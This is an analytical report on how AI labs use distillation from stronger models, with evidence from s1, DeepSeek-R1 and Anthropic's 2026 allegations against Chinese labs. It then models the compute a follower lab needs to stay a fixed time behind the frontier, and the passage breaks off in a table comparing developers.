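Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the Natural Questions benchmark. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 20% to 27%, closing more than half the gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that imitating ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied dataset, and that a better base model would help more.

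The study by Gudibande and colleagues is a poor guide to what distillation can do now, because its base models were weak and ChatGPT did not yet reason at length. But its argument that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities a model gained in pre-training fits later experiments well.

### A thousand examples

By early 2025, followers had much better base models and could learn from teachers that wrote out long chains of reasoning. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them. They chose 1,000 examples from 50 subjects, mostly questions that the student model couldn't yet solve. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this cost about $14.

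The table compares this model with others that started from Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Muennighoff and colleagues took most of the figures from the developers' own reports.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None from a reasoning model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 from QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
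| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

With a thousand examples, s1 gained about half as much on AIME as DeepSeek did with 800,000. The quality of the teacher also mattered. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples, but Bespoke-32B scored 20 points higher. Its teacher scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for Sky-T1's.

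Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's AIME score to 56.7% by making it think for longer. Whenever the model was about to stop, their software prevented it and added the word "Wait". Gemini, the teacher model, scored 60.0%, a difference of one question on the 30-question test.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Choosing 1,000 at random, or only by length or variety, gave much worse results, while training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the chosen 1,000. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the small set to be correct. The set probably taught the student to use the mathematics it already knew, by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. A set that small, with almost half its answers wrong, can't have taught it much new mathematics.

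DeepSeek also compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, while the model distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, but a follower that can use a finished teacher doesn't pay that cost.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the students only on R1's text, although Epoch AI describes them as having learned from R1's probabilities. Any follower with ordinary access to a teacher that shows its reasoning could have used the same method.

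Smaller models distilled from R1 kept less of its ability. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on AIME, the 7-billion one 55.5% and the 1.5-billion one 28.9%. But even the smallest scored 83.9% on MATH, so a follower that tested its model only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had copied.

### What the newer experiments add

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested newer teachers by training separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the original model scored 0.8%, a copy trained only on questions and final answers scored 3.4%, and the copies trained on reasoning scored 52% to 55%.

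Much of that jump probably comes from learning to write out the steps, since a small model that has to answer immediately can't do multi-step arithmetic. The gain was far smaller on the harder MATH problems, where training on answers gave 11% and training on reasoning gave 12% to 16%. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full text but still improved the student noticeably. Showing users only a summary therefore makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

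All these experiments used distillation after pre-training. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied it during pre-training, with the student learning to match the teacher's probabilities throughout. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and measured how well each predicted new text.

When a teacher model already existed, distillation produced a better student than ordinary pre-training, up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary pre-training caught up, because a model trained on enough text learns everything its size allows, while a distilled student usually remains limited by its teacher. A developer that had to train a teacher just to make one student would have done better to train the student normally.

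These results favour followers, which have little compute and can use teachers that someone else paid for. But running a model takes about a third as many operations per parameter and token as training it, so running a teacher with ten times the student's parameters takes over three times as much compute per token as training the student.

A teacher can also be too strong for its student. When Busbridge and colleagues used stronger teachers, the students improved at first and then got worse, because they could no longer match what the teacher did. This should be less of a problem for a model close to the frontier than for a small one, but they didn't test it at that scale. A low loss on text also doesn't guarantee that a model can carry out long tasks.

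### When a student can pass its teacher

A student trained only to copy its teacher will usually end up somewhat worse. There are several ways around this.

The follower can train the student on only the teacher's best answers. If the teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of four, a program can pick out the correct attempt, so the student learns from work better than the teacher's average. DeepSeek did this while developing R1. It trained the intermediate model Dev3 largely on correct answers from Dev2, and Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on AIME.

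A student can also start from a better base. In some runs by Busbridge and colleagues, the student predicted text better than its teacher. Another option is to continue training the student with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, believes something like this has happened inside Anthropic. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of that lead to good distillation from Opus.

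Chinese models may also have surpassed their alleged teachers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had beaten its alleged teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, on ten tests of breaking into software. The tests used flaws that Lebovic's team had found but not made public, so GLM-5.1 is unlikely to have memorised them.

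Ten tests are a small sample, and refusals may have lowered Opus's scores if it treated some of the tasks as attacks. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much GLM-5.1 learned from Opus. Still, the result contradicts the idea that a distilled model must be worse than its teacher at everything. But GLM-5.1 had not passed the frontier, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already out and both did better.

### What Anthropic reported

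In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges that violated the company's terms of service. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind its claims.

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table applies the same assumption to each lab. The last column compares the result with Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, about 20 billion tokens.

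| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 7–16 times |

MiniMax could therefore have collected several times as much text as was used for fine-tuning in a fully documented post-training run. Lambert thinks the combined amount for Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, and considers ten times Olmo's fine-tuning data a reasonable amount to use.

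These totals may be too high. Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges, and coding agents often resend the same files and history with each request, so some of the text may be repeated. Or the totals may be too low, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own models, and the laboratories may have used other American models too.

The numbers of distillation exchanges look smaller when compared with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' Inkling made over twice as many attempts during post-training as the exchanges Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, and Inkling had to generate those attempts itself.

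A third of Lambert's total would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's fine-tuning dataset, which the Center for a New American Security puts at 6.4 billion tokens. That is roughly one order of magnitude, though the center claims that even a third would exceed the dataset "by orders of magnitude". By the same conversion, DeepSeek's own share of the total was smaller than R1's dataset.

Lambert calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The small number of exchanges isn't enough to prove this, since s1 improved greatly with 1,000 examples. But s1 started from a model that had never learned to reason at length, while DeepSeek had been building reasoning models for over a year. Its models would have learned much less from another few billion tokens of the same kind.

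The content of the exchanges matters more than their number. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a rubric, and rewrite politically sensitive replies to suit Chinese censorship. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis, vision and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, evidently because it saw value in distilling from a newer model.

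### Do Kimi K3's cyber scores reveal its teacher?

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 has weak cyber scores because Claude refuses to help with attacks, which would support the claim that K3 learned from Claude.

K3 seems to have a general weakness on very hard or long tasks, and cyber security has many of both. If Claude's refusals were the main cause of its lag in cyber security, K3 should do much better on equally hard tasks that Claude is willing to help with. But K3 was also behind on FrontierMath, and Claude doesn't refuse mathematics. Refusals also don't explain why K3 usually failed to finish a long simulated attack that it completed once.

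Z.ai's GLM-5.1 also counts against the argument. If Z.ai did distill it from Opus 4.6, Z.ai would have met the same refusals, yet GLM-5.1 did better than Opus on Lebovic's tests. Anthropic also doesn't list cyber attacks among the skills Moonshot targeted, so a shortage of examples could reflect Moonshot's priorities as easily as Claude's refusals.

The Center for a New American Security believes that distillation matters a great deal, but it accepts that outsiders can't infer this from uneven scores. Chinese models do well in science and coding and worse on abstract puzzles, which could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because their developers focused their limited resources on the skills that sell. The same two explanations could account for K3's cyber scores, and a fair test would need to compare K3 with a version trained without Claude's answers.

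### How much of the catch-up?

Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The Center for a New American Security argues that these are competent companies in a very competitive market, so they wouldn't go to this trouble if it didn't help them. It also says that China has few companies selling expert-written data and training environments of the kind American laboratories buy, so Claude may be filling that gap.

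These are good reasons to think that distillation is worth its cost, but that cost is very low. API access is far cheaper than paying experts or buying chips, so a laboratory would use distillation even for a modest improvement. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it supports export controls on chips. If Chinese progress came mainly from distillation, it would be weaker evidence that the controls had failed.

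The main argument against a large role for distillation is that most of the recent gains in reasoning have come from reinforcement learning. Distilled examples give a model a start, but it then has to learn from its own attempts, which the teacher can't supply. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek managed without that start when it trained R1-Zero, which even did better than the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond, with 75.8% to R1's 71.5%. R1-Zero's weaknesses were elsewhere. It scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions precisely, where R1 scored 83.3%, and 12.2% on a test of editing code, where R1 scored 53.3%. Later training, which began with R1-Zero's own answers, fixed much of this. (The OpenAI output in its base model's web data means that R1-Zero wasn't completely free of teachers.)

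The argument from reinforcement learning is weaker for tasks that a program can't easily check. For these tasks, a strong teacher model can write the problems and grade the attempts, so it can help during reinforcement learning as well as before it. Anthropic reports both uses. A laboratory could pay people to do the same work, but that would be slower and more expensive.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three laboratories, yet is still one of China's strongest developers. If Claude's answers explained most of the catch-up, we would expect MiniMax, which had the most exchanges, to lead. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek may have distilled other models too, and the laboratories differ in staff, chips and much else.

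Distillation also narrows the gap only if followers benefit more from it than leaders do, and it is common across the industry. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Leaders distil their own unreleased models, so they have better teachers than any follower has. Followers probably still gain more, because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from.

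Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he knew of no good quantitative estimate of distillation's contribution. None seems to have appeared since. In July, Sokhansanj still described the contribution as unknown and suggested that CAISI should measure it. The closest thing to an estimate came in April, when Epoch AI made what it called a weak guess that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, though not ten times less. Epoch based this on a few benchmarks and on how small OpenAI's distilled models appear to be, and it did not convert the saving into months.

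Measuring distillation's contribution properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. The Center for a New American Security explains that outsiders have neither the Chinese laboratories' starting models nor their data, and that runs of this size cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but the results might not apply to a model like K3. The laboratories could run a limited version by leaving Claude's answers out of one round of fine-tuning, and some may well have done so without publishing.

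The evidence so far suggests that distillation helps most at the start. A laboratory with no reasoning model, or no data for a particular skill, can gain in days what would otherwise take months. A laboratory that already has good base models and its own reinforcement learning gains less, mainly cheaper data and better grading. Without a closed model to distill from, it would probably keep advancing, but somewhat more slowly.

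A laboratory cut off from Claude or GPT could also switch to an open-weight teacher. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. A single follower's loss is therefore the difference between the best closed teacher and the best open one. The loss could be larger if all followers were cut off, because the open teachers may get some of their own ability from closed models.

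## How much compute does it take to stay a fixed time behind?

Published methods, open weights and distillation let a follower match an older frontier model with less training compute than the leader used. But the frontier advances while the follower trains, so the compute needed to stay a fixed time behind, such as six months, depends on how fast the leaders add compute, how fast methods improve, and how soon the follower learns about the improvements.

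### A formula for the lag

This derivation is rough and does not come from a published source. It relies on the standard ideas of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a unit of training compute produces, and effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Two models with the same effective compute should be about equally capable.

Suppose the leaders' training compute grows g-fold a year and their algorithmic efficiency grows a-fold. L years ago, they used g^(−L) of today's compute, and their methods were a^(−L) times as efficient as today's. A follower with a lag of L has to match that effective compute now. It knows the methods the leaders had d years ago, where d is its knowledge lag, so its efficiency is a^(−d) of today's. The fraction of current frontier compute it needs is therefore

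g^(−L) × a^(−(L−d)).

The first factor is there because the leaders used less compute in the past. The second is there because the follower can use better methods than the leaders had at the time, as long as it has learned them in less than L years.

For an example, take g = 5 and a = 3. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models and note that the very best models have followed a steeper path, so 5 is a reasonable round number. The follower then needs these shares of the frontier's current compute:

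| Knowledge lag | To stay six months behind | To stay twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 7% |
| Three months | 34% | 9% |
| As long as the capability lag | 45% | 20% |

In the last row, the follower uses only the methods the leaders had when they reached the same capability, so it needs as much compute as they did.

The same equation can be solved for the lag:

L = [ln(frontier compute / follower compute) + d ln a] / ln(ga).

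With a tenth of the frontier's compute and no knowledge lag, the follower is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, behind. Each month of knowledge lag adds about 0.4 months to that gap. If the follower makes a discovery that doubles its efficiency and keeps it to itself, the gap shrinks by about three months.

The formula leaves out the time needed to train and release a model, so it gives a lag of zero for a follower with as much compute as the leaders and no knowledge lag. It also assumes that all laboratories with the same methods use them equally well.

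### The budget has to keep growing

To stay a fixed time behind, a follower needs a fixed share of the frontier's compute. If the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year, the follower's must too. The table shows how the lag changes if the follower's compute grows more slowly.

| Yearly growth in the follower's compute | Added to the lag each year |
|---|---|
| Fivefold | Nothing |
| Fourfold | 1.0 months |
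| Threefold | 2.3 months |
| Twofold | 4.1 months |
| No growth | 7.1 months |

Even if a follower's compute doesn't grow, its models keep improving because its methods do. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects of cheaper chips and better methods. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to reach every year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model every year. The leaders benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead while everyone else gains access to the capabilities the leaders had before.

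A project that aims only to match today's frontier capability can therefore reduce the compute it needs by waiting. With g = 5 and a = 3, it needs a third as much after one year and a ninth as much after two. Waiting doesn't help a project that aims to stay six months behind, because the frontier keeps advancing.

Spending doesn't have to grow quite as fast as compute, because chips improve. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubles about every two years, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires spending about 3.5 times as much each year. Suppose a leader's final training run costs $500 million. A follower six months behind, with no knowledge lag, would pay about $130 million. If the trend continued for three years, the leader's run would cost $22 billion and the follower's $5.7 billion. Leaders may well be unable to sustain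 this growth, as Pilz and colleagues point out, but a public project would need more than the first year's money to stay a fixed time behind.

A slowdown at the frontier would make a follower's budget easier to plan, but a given shortage of compute would put the follower more months behind. If g fell to 2, a follower with a tenth of the frontier's compute would be 15 months behind instead of 10, though it would need much less new compute to keep that lag from growing.

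Tasks near their performance ceiling are an exception. Once a model does a task almost perfectly, extra compute hardly helps the leader, and followers can catch up. Strong models are close to that point in competition mathematics. On tasks with a lot of room for improvement, such as long software projects, the leaders continue to gain from their larger budgets.

### How quickly do methods improve?

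The value of a is much less certain than the formula makes it look. The figure of 3 comes from work by Anson Ho and others in 2024, which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The figure leaves out gains from post-training, including those in reasoning models.

Ho's later work includes some of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

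C = k ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute when the recipe is fixed, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

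That estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation k comes from. Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9. They excluded distilled models, so the result measures progress at the frontier better than it measures what a follower can achieve.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it, which is closer to the follower's problem. The analysis sorts models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line to the falling compute of the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median decline is 16-fold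 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

This catch-up rate includes the benefits of distillation and of knowing that a capability is possible. It can replace *a* in the formula when *d* is zero, because it already describes what the best follower at each date achieved.

MIRI's individual results ranged from a twofold yearly decline at one score to a 30,000-fold decline at another. A critic in the comments suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 explained the high average, since both used a lot of compute for their capability. Without them the average was 44 and the median was still 16, and the critic withdrew the point. Two other objections seem stronger. Newer models may do better on public tests than in real use, and reasoning models need less training for a given score partly because they use more compute each time they run. MIRI forecast a 20-fold decline for the next year,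 with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic's forecast on the same measure works out to about 13-fold, so they disagreed less than it first appeared.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and others. Its best guess is about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The table shows what each central estimate implies when g is 5 and there is no knowledge lag.

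| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it measures | Compute needed to stay six months behind | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 26% | 10 months |
| 6 | The most capable models (Ho and colleagues) | 18% | 8 months |
| 10 | All training (Epoch AI's guess) | 14% | 7 months |
| 16 | Catch-up, median (MIRI) | 11% | 6 months |
| 60 | Catch-up, weighted average (MIRI) | 6% | 5 months |

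A twentyfold difference in *a* changes the lag by a factor of only 2, but it changes the compute needed to stay six months behind by a factor of 4.5. A project can therefore forecast roughly how far behind it will be more easily than it can work out how much compute it needs for a specific lag.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months. One measures the training compute needed for a fixed result, while another starts from the prices of open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The price-based estimate reflects the cost of running a model, not how much compute a follower needs to train one.

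### Gains that appear only at scale

A leader's efficiency can rise without any new discovery if an existing method works better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

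Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold. Most of the other changes they tested saved less than half the compute at any scale.

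If all the growth in a came from scale, a follower that copied every method would still gain nothing from the passage of time, because the leader's extra efficiency would come from its extra compute. The follower would need 45% of frontier compute to stay six months behind and 20% to stay a year behind, the same as a follower that learned nothing new. With a tenth of frontier compute, it would be 17 months behind. The strongest Chinese laboratories have roughly that share of compute but are much closer to the frontier, so a large part of the efficiency gain must be available to them without the leader's compute.

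The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results for large training runs depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The findings also matter more to a university with a few chips than to Moonshot, which trains at a tenth of the leaders' scale and already gets most of the Transformer's advantage.

A follower also has to find out which methods work at large scale, which is hard to tell from small tests. Some methods look unremarkable in small tests and become valuable only in large ones, while others look promising only in small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A follower that tests published methods only on small models will reject some that would have helped and adopt some that won't.

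Better data may explain much of the rest. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems far too much for changes in model design to explain. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement came from filtered, synthetic and carefully chosen training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small-scale experiments from September 2026 that compared data and model design from 2019 with more recent versions. Taken at face value, the results suggest that most of the progress in pre-training came from data.

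If so, followers can easily get some of the gain, since anyone can download UltraFineWeb, the newer dataset in that experiment. But leading laboratories keep their data mixtures secret. A follower's knowledge lag could be a few weeks for network designs and much longer for data.

### Testing the formula on Kimi K2.5

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11.4 times as much. It marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

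The formula predicts that a laboratory with Moonshot's compute would take 27 months to match GPT-5 if a = 3, and about 13 months if a = 10. Moonshot came close in less than six months. If we count the two scores as equal, the formula fits only with a at about 170.

Converted to the ECI's scale, the value of k from Ho and colleagues means that ten times as much compute adds about nine points if the recipe stays the same. K2.5's 1.8-point shortfall therefore corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute, and accounting for it lowers the required a substantially, to 66. The table changes one more assumption at a time.

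| Assumption | Required a |
|---|---|
| The models are equally capable | 170 |
| K2.5 is 1.8 points weaker | 66 |
| K2.5 is at the bottom of its 90% interval, 3.3 points weaker | 30 |
| K2.5 is 1.8 points weaker and GPT-5 used half the estimated compute | 15 |

Because the models came out less than half a year apart, converting the difference to a yearly rate more than squares any error. Other pairs give even stranger results. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older and used eight times as much compute. That implies a yearly gain of about 4,000-fold. Epoch AI mentions a comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 that would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

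These figures mostly reflect large differences in how much capability laboratories get from their compute, which the formula ignores. They can't be rates of progress. GPT-5 may have used more compute than its capability required, perhaps because OpenAI had other aims for the model. Moonshot also invents its own methods, and some of its advantage on public tests may not carry over to private ones.

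A follower's compute figure also leaves out compute that other developers used. If Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Moonshot's total doesn't include the compute used to train Claude.

A comparison within one laboratory avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December, with estimated training compute of 4.0 × 10²⁴ and 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The score rose from 139.7 to 146.5. The same k implies that DeepSeek's efficiency grew about sevenfold a year, and the values of k from the different Llama generations give a range of 5- to 15-fold. This is close to the estimates for the whole industry, but it still includes any gains from distillation or training towards the tests.

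If methods improve sevenfold a year, they would have improved by a factor of about 2.5 between GPT-5 and K2.5. After adjusting for the difference in scores, Moonshot needed a 7.3-fold improvement, which leaves a factor of about 3 unexplained. That is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but an error of the same size in the estimate for GPT-5 would explain it equally well.

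The ECI can also be used to estimate the lag without a value for a. If having a tenth of the compute lowers a model's score by about nine points, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI finds, the follower should be about eight months behind. The range for k gives a lag of between five and a half and nine and a half months. Epoch AI found a shorter average lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026, but that average counts many near ties as matches. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average is six months, which is within the range. That agreement could be partly luck, because k comes from older models that didn't reason at length.

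### A trick has to help followers more

A follower can become far more efficient without getting any closer to the leader. Epoch AI points out that if a new method helps both sides equally, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. To narrow the gap, the method has to help the follower more than it helps the leader.

Distillation probably passes this test, but published methods pass it less clearly because leaders can read them too. A follower's own inventions help it only until others learn about them, so it loses the advantage as soon as it publishes them.

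Epoch AI expects the laboratories with the most compute to find new methods at least as fast as the others. Testing ideas takes compute, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. Laboratories with little compute could instead invent more, because they have a stronger reason to save it. They also lose less than a leader would if a training run fails, so they can take more risks. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, supports this argument.

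Pilz and colleagues give two more reasons to think that efficiency gains favour the leaders. Large companies can hire more researchers and keep the results private. Several of them, or their partners, also design their own chips. Outsiders can rent some of these chips, but they probably pay more and get access later than the company's own teams.

A method that helps everyone equally can still shorten the measured lag for a while. Suppose a discovery makes all training ten times as effective overnight. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute reaches the level the leaders had the day before, so its lag falls to almost nothing. But the leaders are now far ahead of that level, so the lag grows by a month every month until it returns to its old value.

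Reasoning models may have had this effect. Epoch AI cites a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on some tests. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 and has grown since. That pattern fits a shared jump at least as well as it fits the idea that DeepSeek had found a lasting way around its compute shortage.

### What the final training run leaves out

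DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, which many people took to be the price of catching up. Training used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and tests of designs, methods and data. The $5.6 million also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips and the cost of serving users.

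The formula has the same limitation, because it compares final training runs, whereas most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments, as Epoch AI found. A follower can still gain an advantage by spending a larger share on the final run. The figures in this example are only illustrative:

| Use of compute | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10 | 3 |
| Experiments | 50 | 5 |
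| Serving users | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 10 |

The follower has a tenth of the total compute but almost a third of the compute for final runs. With g = 5 and a = 3, its lag is about five months instead of ten. Measures of training efficiency don't capture this benefit of reuse, which comes from avoiding experiments the leader had to run.

The follower can't cut experiments indefinitely. It needs them to make borrowed methods work on its own models, and they have to grow along with the final run if the value of some methods can be seen only at scale. In the example, cutting experiments from 5 to 3 and adding the difference to the final run would save about another two months, if the final run's quality didn't suffer. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far experiments can be cut before it does.

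Reinforcement learning has made the final run more expensive. R1 added only about 5% to the cost of V3. A year later, Cursor used several times as much compute to adapt Kimi K2.5 as it had taken to train that base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* argues that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains therefore came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning.

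The lack of public data on post-training compute affects estimates of a. An analyst who leaves this compute out will mistake some of the leaders' extra spending for better methods, and a follower that relies on the estimate will budget too little. The missing data could also partly explain why Epoch AI observed capabilities improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

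Serving users brings in revenue, but a laboratory can't use chips for training while they are answering customers' questions. Reasoning models need more chips for serving because they write thousands of words before each answer. Releasing a model's weights lets other companies do some of the hosting, although the developer then gives up part of the income. A publicly funded project could avoid most serving costs while it was only doing research, but it would need many more chips than the formula gives if it wanted millions of people to use its model.

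### Chips for Chinese laboratories

Export controls, as well as money, limit the compute available to Chinese laboratories. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules by slowing the connections between chips. A revision in October 2023 barred the H800 as well.

Epoch AI expects export controls and China's weaker chip production to keep the compute gap from narrowing much over the two or three years from April 2026. It says smuggling and rented cloud computing are ways around the controls, and thinks China has a better chance of catching up in chip production in the longer run. Meanwhile, American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips.

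So far, the gap in training compute between the two countries has grown, though not dramatically. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same and that this is why the capability gap has too. This fits the formula, in which a constant ratio of compute means a constant lag. But there are few reliable figures for total compute, and the best models aren't always those with the largest training runs. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times as much as GPT-5, and scored about three points lower.

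Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". If Chinese laboratories can only triple their compute each year while the frontier grows fivefold, a lag of seven months will become about 14 months after three years. Better access to chips or a slowdown in American spending could prevent this. To offset the shortage through better methods alone, Chinese laboratories would need an extra 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, on top of whatever the leaders gain.

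## Which projects have kept up, and which fell back?

The published lag for open-weight or Chinese models is that of whichever follower is best on a given date. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the laboratory with the best Chinese model on the ECI changed ten times, among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. On 23 April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 kept the Chinese lag under eight months, while DeepSeek, which was about to release V4, was almost a year behind.

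### The best follower and the typical one

More competitors shorten the published lag even if none of them improves. If a laboratory releases a model every ten months, and each one is six months behind the frontier at release, its lag grows to 16 months before the next release and averages 11. If five such laboratories take turns, one of them releases a model every two months. The best model at any date is then six to eight months behind, or seven on average, although each laboratory still averages 11. With ten laboratories, the best model's average lag falls to six and a half months.

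Luck shortens the measured lag further, because the best-follower measure selects models that turned out better than their developers usually manage, as well as models whose scores happen to be too high. The ECI's usual margin of error of two or three points equals about two months of progress at the frontier's current speed. According to yaroslavvb, only 23 of 324 open models ever became the best open model on the Artificial Analysis index.

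The table compares developers using Epoch AI's September data. For each developer's best scored model as of 1 September 2026, it shows how many months had passed since Epoch's trend line for the frontier reached that model's score.

| Developer | Best scored model | Months behind the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 2.3 |
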